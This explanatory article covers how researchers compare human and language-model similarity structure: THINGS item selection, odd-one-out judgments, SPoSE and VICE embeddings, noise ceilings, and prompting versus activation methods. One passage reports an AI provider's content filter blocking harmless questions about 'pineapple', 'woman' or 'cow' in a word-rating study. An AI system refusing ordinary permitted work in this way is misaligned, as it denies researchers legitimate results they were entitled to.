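# Comparing human and model similarity structure as a measure of shared concepts

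## Comparing relations between concepts instead of counting concepts

Similarity comparison measures how closely a computer system's organisation of concepts matches people's. Researchers choose a set of items, usually words or pictures, and measure how similar people find each pair. They then measure how similar the same pairs are for a model and compute how well the two patterns match. Psychologists laid the groundwork in the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists turned it into a general technique in 2008, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field has no settled name for what it measures. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, list "latent space alignment", "conceptual alignment" and "systems alignment" among the labels in use.

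A concept here means whatever a person or system uses to treat different things as one kind, so that a poodle and a wolfhound both count as dogs. Concepts are part of a world model, which is what a person or system represents about how things are and how they relate, and uses to predict and act. Coverage is the share of human concepts, or of human knowledge, that an AI model has. When people ask whether an AI system understands the world, most of them probably want to know its coverage, but nobody knows how to measure that directly.

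### The inventory problem

Researchers do not agree on a list of human concepts, a rule for deciding whether two entries on the list are different concepts, or a test for whether a model has a given concept. Supporting a claim that a language model covers 80% of human concepts would require all three.

A dictionary can't serve as a list of concepts because words and concepts don't match one to one. "Bank" is one word for at least two concepts. People also recognise many things they have no word for, such as the sidestepping of two strangers who try to pass each other in a corridor, and an English dictionary leaves out distinctions made only in other languages.

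The rule matters even more because the percentage depends on it. Suppose a model has 800 of the 1,000 concepts on a list. If a second compiler splits 100 of those 800 into five each, and the model has all of the resulting concepts, the list grows to 1,400 entries, the model has 1,200 of them, and its coverage rises from 80% to 86%. If the compiler instead splits 100 of the missing concepts into five each, the same model's coverage falls to 57%.

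A thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggests that careful observation cannot show which way of dividing things up is right. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the thought experiment to AI. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and each meaning fits everything the linguist sees the speaker do. Quine was writing about translation, but if behaviour cannot show whether the speaker and the linguist have the same concept, it cannot show how to count their concepts either.

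In an account that goes back to Aristotle, a concept consists of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does, so a test for whether a model has a concept could ask it for those conditions. But experiments by Eleanor Rosch and others from the 1970s on showed that people do not form or use concepts that way, as *Concept Formation* recounts. The best-known replacement is prototype theory, which holds that some members represent a concept better than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A test based on this theory would check whether the model grades examples as people do, and a model could give a faultless definition of "bird" and still fail it. Rane and colleagues imagine a child who recognises apples by sight within 18 months, knows what it is like to hold, bite and taste one within 36 months, and uses the word "apple" reliably within five years.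 It is unclear at which stage the child has the concept, and a model trained on text alone might reach the last stage without going through the first two.

### Matching relations

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman published an idea that does not require an inventory of concepts. They were asking in what sense something in the head can represent something outside it. The traditional answer was that the representation resembles the thing. Shepard and Chipman argued that the relations among representations should instead resemble the relations among the things represented. As *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases them, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard and Chipman called this a second-order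 isomorphism. An isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure, and this one is second-order because it holds between two sets of relations, not between each thing and its own representation.

*Renewing the respect for similarity* points out another flaw in the older picture. A representation that resembles its object only postpones the problem of making sense of the object, because something in the head would still have to look at the little square and recognise it.

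Relations between concepts can be compared across people and machines even when the two represent concepts in different formats. A person's concept of a dog is a pattern of activity across nerve cells, and a language model's is a pattern across thousands of numbers. There is no sensible way to compare these patterns directly, but we can check whether dog is nearer to cat than to hammer in both.

Cowley and colleagues recently showed that relations between concepts can match even when the underlying representations do not, although they compared two domains inside a single model, not a model with a person. They took Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and extracted its internal representations of 18 words for states of water ("icy water", "snow", "steam") and of temperatures in degrees Celsius. Within each domain, they looked at the change from one item to another, such as from icy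 water to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C, and measured how similar each change was to every other. The two patterns of similarity agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the average correlation fell to 0.31. It did not fall to zero because two changes that share an endpoint are alike whatever the labels. But the changes themselves pointed in almost unrelated directions across the two domains. Their average cosine was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones, so the model had almost no "warmer" direction common to both domains.

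### From an idea about minds to a general method

Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. To test computer models of vision against brain recordings, they seemed to need to know which unit in the model corresponds to which measurement, whether of a single cell or a voxel, the small block of tissue that a brain scanner registers as one point. A similar problem arises in comparing different kinds of recording, different people, or humans with other species. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

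Such a table is a dissimilarity matrix. It has a row and a column for every item, and each cell holds the distance between two items. The diagonal is all zeros, since nothing differs from itself, and the two halves normally mirror each other, so *n* items yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2 informative distances, which is six for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the matrix as a record of which distinctions a system preserves and which it disregards. If the distance between two items is zero, the system treats them as the same, as far as the measurement can show.

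Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such matrices over the same items, one from each system. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe three steps: measure the pattern that each item evokes, compute the distance between each pair of patterns, and correlate the resulting matrix with the other system's matrix. No step requires mapping units in one system to units in the other. In an early and influential application, which *Representational maps in the brain* reviews, Kriegeskorte and co-workers showed pictures of animate and inanimate objects to humans in a scanner and to monkeys with electrodes in the corresponding brain region, then compared the two species' matrices.

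A matrix can be built from behaviour as well as from brain activity. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge lists three suitable kinds of behaviour: explicit judgments of dissimilarity, how often people confuse two items, and how long they take to choose between them. The method can therefore be used on language models, many of which outsiders can study only through their answers. A researcher can ask a person and a model the same question, such as "How similar are these two colours?", and build a matrix from each set of answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's answers about colours, which it had never seen, reproduce patterns found in human judgments. For musical pitch, GPT-3 rated notes as less similar the further apart they were, but more similar again at an octave, as human listeners do.

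### Dog, cat, hammer, saw

The words dog, cat, hammer and saw form six pairs. Most people will put dog close to cat and hammer close to saw, and each animal far from each tool, so their matrix has two small distances and four large ones. This pattern of distances across all the pairs is the set's similarity structure.

If a model has the same two small distances and four large ones, its structure over these items matches the human one, however it encodes dog internally. A model that compared the words by spelling would place dog, cat and saw close together, because each has three letters, and hammer far from all of them. Its distance matrix would then clearly differ from the human one.

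People find it awkward to put numbers on distances, so researchers often use the simpler odd-one-out task, in which people pick which of three items is least like the other two. Given dog, cat and saw, people pick saw. Given dog, hammer and saw, they pick dog, whereas the spelling model would pick hammer. Each answer shows that one pair is closer than the other two pairs, and with enough answers a researcher can reconstruct the distances.

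Any two things are alike in some respect. A toddler should not grab a dog or a saw, and neither a dog nor a hammer is any use for cutting wood. Philosophers have therefore long suspected that calling two things "similar" is fairly uninformative unless we specify in what way. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took this concern seriously but argued that the act of comparing fixes the relevant respects in a systematic way. For example, when people compare a dog with a cat and a saw, they notice the difference between animals and tools without being prompted. If they are right, similarity judgments are orderly enough to use as a measure. But the judgments still depend on which items are compared together, so two studies with different item sets may be drawing out different respects.

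### Why anyone wants the measure for AI

People instruct AI systems in words, and a system interprets those words using its own concepts. An instruction never to endanger a pedestrian protects only the people who fall under the system's concept of a pedestrian. Rane and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber that killed a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and they attribute the death to the software having no concept of people crossing outside crosswalks. They also mention an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" based on the snow in the background. Its makers chose the training pictures to produce this fault, so the example shows that such faults can happen but not how often they do.

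Their most telling example is about young children, who believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child asked to share juice fairly may therefore fill the two glasses to the same height. The child wants to be fair and has followed the instruction, but has the wrong concept of "how much".

Rane and colleagues argue from cases like these that concept alignment has to come before value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. People who disagree about values still mostly share the concepts they use to express the disagreement, because they have similar bodies, experiences and languages. We cannot assume that a machine shares these concepts, even if it uses language fluently. As Quine argued, many different concepts can be consistent with the same correct use of a word.

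The argument arguably proves too much if it is read as requiring identical concepts, since people do not have those either. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, while another thinks of a tart green one. Concepts such as "love" and "democracy" vary even more, yet people cooperate and clear up misunderstandings as they go. Rane and colleagues accept this, and their standard is that models share concepts with people to the degree that people share them with one another. They add that matching geometry suggests but does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do. Philosophers have long disputed how far shared structure can determine the content of concepts. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* points out that comparing similarities does not by itself establish whether two representations capture the same information about the world. It credits Goldstone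 and Rogosky (2002) with a method for answering that question, which matches concepts across two systems without needing any pairs in advance.

Even so, the measure could catch some failures early. Suppose a driving system is tested on items that include pedestrian, cyclist, jaywalker and lamp post. If the system places jaywalker nearer to lamp post than to pedestrian, its similarity matrix will show the error before the car is on the road, but only if someone thought to include jaywalker.

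### What a match is evidence for

When a model closely matches people on dog, cat, hammer and saw, the comparison directly shows only that the model relates these items to one another as people do.

A model that matches people's distances may not encode what people know about the items. It could place dog beside cat only because both are animals, and encode nothing about barking, leads, rabies or burying bones. The six distances would be much the same. Information about an item affects the matrix only where it moves that item relative to the others in the set.

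The matrix can't show whether the model has concepts that have no row in it, such as mortgage or grief. To draw any conclusion about them, a researcher has to assume that the chosen items represent the rest, and whether they do depends on how the researcher chose them.

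## Choosing the concepts and collecting human judgments

A similarity score generalizes at most from the items tested to the longer list they were drawn from, and only if the researcher sampled that list without bias. Anyone judging a claim about a model's concepts should therefore look at the item set first.

Many recent comparisons take their items from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with at least 12 photographs of each. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) describe how they chose the objects.

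### From 40,000 words to 1,854 objects

The researchers began with about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions. Between 25 and 30 people had rated each one for concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (something a person can experience directly through the senses). As a first step, the researchers kept only the 8,671 nouns that scored 4 or more, which excluded abstract nouns such as "fairness".

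They then went through the remaining words by hand and removed places a person can walk around in ("garden"), people in roles ("doctor") or relationships ("father"), extinct or imaginary creatures ("dinosaur", "dragon"), internal organs, sounds, actions, times of day, units of measurement, celestial bodies, drugs, fabrics, and anything a viewer would have to read to recognise, such as a newspaper. This left 3,397 words. Most of these rules make sense for a picture database, but they mean that a comparison on THINGS items can't include a doctor, a father or a garden. The rule against people in roles would probably also have excluded "jaywalker", which a driving system has to recognise.

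Next, two raters matched each remaining word to its meanings in WordNet, a lexical database with a separate entry for each sense of a word. "Bat" became two items, the animal and the club, while "couch" and "sofa" became one. The raters agreed about 83% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. This process left 3,228 concepts.

Finally, the researchers showed online workers one photograph of each concept and asked them to name it. They dropped 1,374 concepts based on the answers. Workers gave 706 of these a more general name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. They named another 630 inconsistently, and for the remaining 38 they named the whole object when the photograph was meant to show a part.

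Under the naming test, two entries are different concepts if people give them different names in a photograph. This rule is workable, but it follows English vocabulary. English has many names for dishes, and food and drink make up about one item in eight. Hebart and colleagues concede that a list of nouns may favour areas with many words over areas that are prominent in people's thinking, and they do not present the list as complete. They were also surprised that only about 11% of the objects are animate, even counting people and body parts, and that about two thirds are artificial.

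A second list can cover some of the concepts that THINGS omits. Fabrics and other materials are largely missing from it, but *Core dimensions of human material perception* separately sampled 200 classes of material, represented them with 600 photographs, and collected over 1.8 million similarity judgments about them. Abstract words and verbs could also have their own lists. Causal and procedural knowledge is harder to add because much of it does not consist of separate items that can each have a row in a dissimilarity matrix. THINGS includes "mosquito" and "chainsaw", but the fact that mosquitoes spread malaria is about how two things are connected, and starting a chainsaw safely is a sequence of steps.

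### A list to sample from

Researchers who compare similarity structure still need a list of concepts to sample from, though it need not be a full inventory of human concepts. Survey researchers call such a list a sampling frame. Results apply to the kinds of concepts on the list, and extending them to other concepts requires a separate argument. THINGS, for example, covers only objects that can be named and pictured.

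Unlike an inventory, a sampling frame can be incomplete, and researchers can disagree about where one concept ends and the next begins, provided that they publish the list and limit their conclusions to the concepts it covers. Splitting "pasta" into ravioli, tortellini and six others no longer changes a percentage of concepts known, but it does give pasta more influence on the score, because pasta then takes up more rows in the matrix.

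Item sets range from a few dozen items to a few thousand. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) checked their data against older similarity ratings of several small sets, including one of 30 foods. Thirty items make only 435 pairs, so a researcher can measure every pair and detect fine distinctions between foods. But because the set contains only foods, a model could match people on every pair and still fail to distinguish food from other categories, such as furniture.

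*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 objects from THINGS, such as "lion", "banjo" and "taxi", chosen to vary in familiarity, size, and whether they are alive or man-made. Such a set can show whether a model separates broad categories, although some categories have few members. The only plants, for example, are "flower" and "gourd". The set also doesn't keep the proportions of THINGS. The researchers label 31 of the 128 objects (24%) as food, about twice the share in the full list.

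Studdiford and colleagues also ran their comparison on 213 emotion words, including "dread", "love" and "alienation", which the concreteness threshold would have kept out of THINGS. This extends the comparison to one more domain, but good scores on objects and emotions apply only to those two lists, and averaging them would not produce a score for concepts in general.

In their appendix, Studdiford and colleagues tested how well the set of 128 items represents all 1,854. They collected 1.2 million judgments covering the full list from two models, one that had scored among the best on the 128 items and one that had scored among the worst. They then scored the 128 items twice, once from an embedding of those items alone and once from their positions in an embedding of all 1,854. The two scores did not differ significantly for the stronger model and differed slightly for the weaker one.

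The check shows that the presence of the other 1,726 items hardly changes the score for these 128, but not that the other items would have scored the same, because neither score included them. To test that, the researchers could have drawn several sets of 128 at random and compared their scores. Random draws would also have given a margin of error for THINGS as a whole, which a hand-balanced set does not provide.

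### Five ways of asking

The most direct method is to show people two items and ask them to rate their similarity, say from 1 to 7. Rating every pair once takes 8,128 answers for 128 items and 1,717,731 for THINGS, not counting repeats to check reliability. Although the ratings look like distances, one person's 5 may be another's 3. Raters also have to supply their own standard of comparison. A rater might give a dog and a cat a 6 when thinking of hammers but a 2 when thinking of wolves, and the rating doesn't show which comparison the rater had in mind.

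Arranging items on a screen is faster. People drag pictures so that similar ones end up close together, and each arrangement yields a distance for every pair in view. *MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) used this method for 240 categories of 16 or 17 photographs each, and a single arrangement of 17 pictures gives 136 distances. But on a flat screen, at most three items can all be equally far apart, so someone who finds a dog, a hammer, a cupcake and a taxi equally unlike one another has to misreport at least one distance. Repeating the task with different selections of items reduces this distortion. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants kept arranging varying numbers of objects until their arrangements reached a set level of consistency.

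In feature listing, people write down the properties of one item at a time, and the researcher treats items with overlapping lists as similar. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, describe two large collections, one with 2,526 features for 541 objects and the other with 5,929 for 638. Each took a great deal of human labour, but the lists show what people know about an item, which similarity judgments do not. However, people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, note that someone may write that a creature lives in Florida but forget to write that it is an animal. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that hardly anyone lists "can be thrown" for a tomato. Feature lists also record each feature only as present or absent, not by degree.

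The remaining two methods use triplets. In the anchored version, a person sees one item and says which of two others is more like it, such as whether a lion is more like an owl or a banjo. In the odd-one-out version, a person picks the item least like the other two, which in effect selects the most similar of the three pairs. Neither version needs a rating scale, and each answer takes a few seconds. But each answer contains very little information. It shows which pair is more similar but not by how much, and a person who has no basis for choosing still has to pick an option. There are also far too many triplets to ask about them all, with 341,376 for 128 items and 1.06 billion for THINGS.

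Studdiford and colleagues treat odd-one-out and anchored questions as equivalent. Their results depend on this, because their human data come from odd-one-out judgments of photographs, while their models answered anchored questions in words. An anchored question, such as whether an owl or a banjo is more like a lion, does not require comparing the owl with the banjo, as an odd-one-out question does. To support the equivalence, they fitted people's anchored judgments of 77 items with both the embedding method they had used for models and the one used for the human data, and got almost the same embedding. This is good evidence that the fitting method makes little difference, but both fits used the same anchored answers, so the test does not show whether changing the question matters.

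Researchers also can't rely on earlier work to tell them whether different similarity tasks measure the same thing. *What does perceived similarity measure?* set out to compare eight tasks, with 100 people on each, because so little was known about this. It is safer for a new study to ask people and models the same question.

### From odd-one-out answers to an embedding

Researchers don't ask people about most of the possible triplets, so they need a model of how people choose to predict the missing answers. Zheng and colleagues introduced the model used for the THINGS data, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each item a vector with one number per dimension. Each number is zero or greater and represents how strongly the item has some quality.

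The similarity of two items is the inner product of their vectors. To compute it, multiply the two items' entries on each dimension and add up the products:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = sum over all dimensions *f* of *x*(*i*, *f*) × *x*(*j*, *f*)

Suppose there are four dimensions: animal, dog-like, cat-like and tool. Dog might have the vector (1.2, 1, 0, 0), cat (1.2, 0, 1, 0) and hammer (0, 0, 0, 1.5). Dog and cat overlap only on the first dimension, so their similarity is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and each has a similarity of 0 to hammer. Because no entry is negative, items become similar only by sharing a quality, so the fact that neither dog nor cat is a tool adds nothing to their similarity.

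People don't always give the same answer, so the model predicts probabilities. When someone sees items *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that they judge *i* and *j* the closest pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

*P*(*i*, *j* | *k*) = exp *S*(*i*, *j*) / [exp *S*(*i*, *j*) + exp *S*(*i*, *k*) + exp *S*(*j*, *k*)]

This formula is a three-way softmax, which turns the three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. For dog, cat and hammer, the exponentials are 4.22, 1 and 1, so the model predicts that 68% of people will pick the hammer.

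Fitting the model means finding the vectors that make the recorded answers most probable, subject to a penalty on large entries. A computer minimises

− sum over all answers of log *P*(chosen pair) + λ × sum of all entries in all vectors

The penalty makes the vectors sparse, because an entry shrinks towards zero unless it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers choose the value that best predicts held-out answers. (Zheng and colleagues omit the formula's first minus sign, an error that would reward bad predictions. Muttenthaler and colleagues print it correctly.) The fit starts with 90 dimensions, and the researchers discard those whose entries all end up close to zero.

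The remaining dimensions are fairly easy to interpret. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) fitted 1.46 million answers, covering about 0.14% of all possible triplets, and obtained 49 dimensions, such as being colourful or related to animals. According to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*, the researchers were betting that people's mental space of objects has far fewer dimensions than there are objects. The larger 2023 dataset yielded 66 dimensions, partly because some of the earlier ones split. For instance, one that had mixed "green" with "plant-related" became two.

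SPoSE finds slightly different dimensions each time it runs because the fit starts from random numbers. Hebart and colleagues ran it 72 times and kept the most reproducible result. Muttenthaler and colleagues built a successor, VICE, that estimates an uncertainty for every entry and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects clearly have it. VICE replaces SPoSE's penalty with the assumption that most entries are near zero while the rest can vary widely. On about 1.5 million THINGS judgments, the two methods predicted people's choices about equally well (63.8% and 63.7%), but VICE needed fewer dimensions and they were more consistent across runs. VICE is more useful for small studies, because with 5% of the data it did much better than SPoSE, which barely beat guessing.

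### Similar in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to calling two things similar without saying in what respect. He observed that at an airport check-in, an onlooker may sort the luggage by shape and colour, a passenger by owner and destination, and the pilot by weight. In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity* (2024), Pitchford, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues had people rate objects separately for meaning, overall shape and internal features. They suggest that similarity may have no definition apart from the task that measures it.

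The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that the available choices can easily change which features people use to judge similarity. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, the most common answer was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common answer was Hungary. People had focused on politics when Poland was a choice, which in the 1970s put Austria with Sweden, but on geography when Norway replaced it.

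Medin, Goldstone and Gentner replied that the act of comparing two things determines, in an orderly way, the respects in which people judge their similarity. Triplet tasks make use of this because the third item provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food. Shown a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both make good projectiles. Researchers can then average over contexts. Hebart and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would group them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects in THINGS, using probabilities from the fitted model.

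The average is stable and well defined, but it covers only the contexts that one item set provides. Suppose we add a wolf with the same vector as the dog from before, and a lion with the same vector as the cat. With a hammer as the third item, the model predicts that 68% of people will pair dog with cat. With the wolf or the lion, it predicts 21%, because most people will pair the dog with the wolf or the cat with the lion instead. So the similarity of dog and cat is about 0.68 in a set with two tools but 0.21 in a set with the wolf and the lion, even though nobody's concept of a dog has changed.

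In THINGS, nearly nine in ten of the possible third items are inanimate, so the average for dog and cat mostly reflects what they have in common as animals. A researcher interested in how people tell animals apart can restrict the third item to animals, as Hebart and colleagues did for several categories. They compared the results with eight older sets of within-category ratings. The larger dataset correlated more strongly than the smaller one with seven of the eight sets, and the average increase in correlation across all eight was 0.04.

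The method is still usable despite Goodman's objection, but the objection limits what a score means. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same items and the same question, and no score measures similarity in general.

### How far people agree with one another

Most THINGS comparisons take their human judgments from the dataset that Hebart and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 4,699,160 odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each judgment, they saw three photographs without labels. They were told to focus on the objects but not how to decide which was the odd one out. The researchers excluded another 818,240 judgments, about 15% of the total, from workers who answered implausibly fast, kept repeating the same response or gave more than three different ages. Workers earned 10 cents for every 20 judgments,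 or about $28,000 in total, including the excluded judgments. At the same rate, asking about each possible triplet once would have cost over $5 million.

People disagree about many triplets, so no model can predict every answer. The best score a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. The researchers estimated it by asking many people about the same 1,000 triplets, finding the share who gave the most popular answer to each, and averaging the shares. They did this with three sets of triplets and got 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67%, each give or take about one percentage point. A perfect model would therefore be right about 68% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This method slightly overstates the ceiling, because one answer will come out ahead by luck even when people have no real preference.

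The SPoSE embedding of the full dataset reached an accuracy of 64.13%, which is between 87% and 90% of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The same accuracy would look mediocre if the target were 100%.

When the researchers showed people the same triplet again 16 to 20 questions later, they gave the same answer 86.34% of the time. Memory probably inflated that figure, but it is far enough above the 68% agreement between people to suggest that some of the disagreement comes from fairly steady individual differences rather than noise. The "human" similarity structure is therefore a composite that possibly no single person has. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that the participants were crowd workers in the United States, and that a chef might sort foods quite differently.

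A ceiling also applies only to the quantity it was computed for. Averaging many answers cancels out much of the disagreement, so two similarity matrices can agree far more closely than two sets of single answers. Zheng and colleagues collected judgments on every triplet that 48 objects can form. Their embedding predicted only 59% of the individual answers, but its similarities for pairs of objects correlated at 0.90 with those derived from people's answers. A study that reports agreement between whole matrices therefore needs a ceiling computed for matrices, rather than the 68% ceiling for single answers.

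### How many judgments to collect

For *n* items in *d* dimensions, a common rule of thumb for the number of triplet judgments is

*n* × *d* × log₂(*n*)

An embedding consists of *n* × *d* numbers, each of which needs roughly log₂ *n* bits of precision. This logarithm is the number of times one has to halve a list of *n* items to single one out. An anchored answer is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit, and the rule is therefore to collect *n* × *d* × log₂ *n* answers. Studdiford and colleagues estimated that 30 dimensions capture over 95% of the variation in the human embedding. For their 128 items, the rule gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 answers.

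The formula in their paper squares the logarithm, which would give 188,160 judgments, but their stated total of 26,900 fits only the version without the square. Their appendix gets 31,288 by using 29 dimensions, a base-10 logarithm and a multiplier of 4. The inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because the theory establishes how fast the required number of judgments grows with the number of items and dimensions but leaves the multiplier open. In the end they collected 35,000 judgments from each model, held back a fifth to test the fit, and used the other 28,000 for the embedding.

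Muttenthaler and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how many odd-one-out judgments are certain to be enough. They round every entry of an embedding to one of five values, which makes the number of possible embeddings finite, though enormous. A standard result in statistics then limits the chance that any of them fits the collected data much better than it would fit new data. If the error rate on new triplets is to be at most 10 percentage points above the rate on the collected ones, with 99.9% confidence, the requirement is

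50 × (*n* × *d* × ln 5 + ln 1000)

For 128 items in 30 dimensions, the formula gives about 309,000 judgments, more than eleven times the rule of thumb. For 1,854 items in 66 dimensions, it gives nearly 10 million, about twice as many as anyone has collected. The formula covers the worst case, and real data require fewer judgments. The rule of thumb gives 1.3 million for the same items and dimensions, and Hebart and colleagues found that predictions had stopped improving by 1.46 million, although new dimensions kept appearing until the dataset was about three times that size. In practice, a researcher can start with the number from the rule of thumb, hold back some of the judgments, and keep collecting until predictions of the held-back judgments stop improving.

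Collecting judgments on a moderately sized set of concepts is affordable with people as well as models. The typical worker in the THINGS study took 2.8 seconds to answer, with half a second between questions, so 35,000 judgments would take about 32 hours. At $15 an hour, that costs less than $500, so a researcher studying concepts such as doctors, gardens or jaywalkers can draw up a new list and ask people about it.

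## Obtaining a model's similarity structure

After people have judged the items, a researcher can obtain the model's similarity structure in two ways. One is to prompt the model with the same task and analyse its answers as they did people's. The other is to feed the model each word, record the numbers its network computes (its activations), and measure the distances between the activations for different words. Reading activations requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can only prompt the strongest systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

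Both routes involve choices that affect the score. Trying many combinations and reporting the best one will overstate the match with people, so it is safer to fix the choices before looking at the human data.

### Prompting the model with the human task

Models usually need stricter instructions than people do. Studdiford and colleagues ended each question with "Respond only with the item name" so that a program could read the answers. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested how much this matters by asking models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. When the prompt contained only the question that people had seen, most models scored around zero because the scoring program did not accept the format of their answers. Telling them to reply with exactly one of the two words was enough for most models, but Phi-3.5-mini did well only after it was also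 told not to answer with the third word and not to write a full sentence. A low score may therefore reflect the format of the answers, so a study should report how many it had to discard.

The order of the options also matters, since a model may favour whichever comes first. In the triplets that Linhardt and colleagues used, the word that most people chose came first 70% of the time, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 70%. They therefore randomised the order and averaged over three runs. Reversing the order made a large difference only for the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Order can also affect comparisons of two items. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a model judged whether two research hypotheses were the same, and swapping them changed 5 of 180 decisions.

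Sampling temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is. At 0 the model picks the most probable word each time, and repeating the 180 comparisons at that setting changed no decisions. But a temperature of 0 hides how close a choice was. A model that gives "owl" a probability of 51% and "banjo" 49% always answers "owl", just like one that gives "owl" 99%. Asking repeatedly at a higher temperature shows the difference, as does reading the probabilities directly where the provider allows it.

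In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had several versions of GPT and some smaller models rate how related pairs of words were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each run collected 4,489 ratings in shuffled order, covering every pair of 67 words both ways round and each word with itself. To imitate a group of participants, they repeated the task up to 24 times under invented names such as "Dr. Kim". With some of these names, OpenAI's content filter blocked questions about "pineapple", "woman" or "cow", which left gaps in the matrix.

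Repeated runs of a model are a poor substitute for a sample of people. *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis* (Ogg and Wolmetz, 2024), a shorter version of the study, found that GPT-4's runs agreed with one another more than people did, even at a temperature of 1. Agreement between runs shows that a model's answers are stable, but it can't be used to estimate the noise ceiling, which depends on how much people disagree.

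### Measuring distances between activations

A language model passes text through layers, often 30 or more, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every piece of the text. The researcher has to pick a layer, and no single layer suits all models. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose almost steadily through the first two thirds of one small model, OpenELM-1.1B, but had two peaks in another, Gemma 2 2B.

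Models process text in pieces called tokens, and a long word can span several. "Chainsaw", for example, might become "chain" and "saw". Linhardt and colleagues used the activations at a word's last token, while Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, averaged over all of its tokens. These methods differ because in models of this kind each token's activations reflect only the text up to that point, so the average includes activations for "chain" that contain no information about "saw".

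The surrounding text also changes the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues placed 5,000 nouns in four contexts: 50 ordinary sentences from the web, whose activations they averaged; a question about the word's meaning; and the instructions for each of two word tasks. They compared the resulting distances between nouns with the models' own answers on one of the tasks. The average correlation was 0.35 for the web sentences, 0.43 for the question about meaning and 0.46 for each set of instructions. The best layer was about 72% of the way through the network with the web sentences but about 30% with the other contexts, so researchers need to choose the context before they choose the layer.

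The last choice is the distance measure. Most of these studies use the cosine, but the activations for different words tend to share a large common component that makes them all look similar. Suppose dog and cat are both (10, 1) and hammer and saw are both (10, −1). The cosine is 1 for dog and cat and 0.98 for dog and hammer, so the model hardly seems to separate animals from tools. If we first subtract the average of the four words, (10, 0), the cosine for dog and hammer drops to −1. This step, called centring, slightly improved the match with people for most of the models that Linhardt and colleagues tested. However, it makes the distances depend on the item set. Adding four plants at (10, 3) would move the average to (10, 1.5) and change the cosine for dog and hammer from −1 to 1.

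Some studies report only each model's best result. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compared models with brain recordings for 180 concepts, repeated the analysis for every layer and every way of combining tokens, and gave only the best result for each model. Linhardt and colleagues give the score of each model's best layer. This favors models with more layers, because they get more chances at a high score. It would be fairer to choose the layer using some of the items and compute the score on the rest.

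### Three tasks, one model

The choice of task can matter more than any of these details. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied 15 tools, such as an anvil and a lawn mower, and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They obtained the human similarity structure in three ways. The first used features that Belgian students had listed in Dutch, after four raters checked which features applied to which items. For the second, 18 online workers in the United States answered 3,600 anchored triplet questions. For the third, ten workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

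The three human structures agreed well despite differences in task, language and country. The distances from features and triplets shared 96% of their variation, those from features and pair ratings 84%, and those from triplets and pair ratings 72%.

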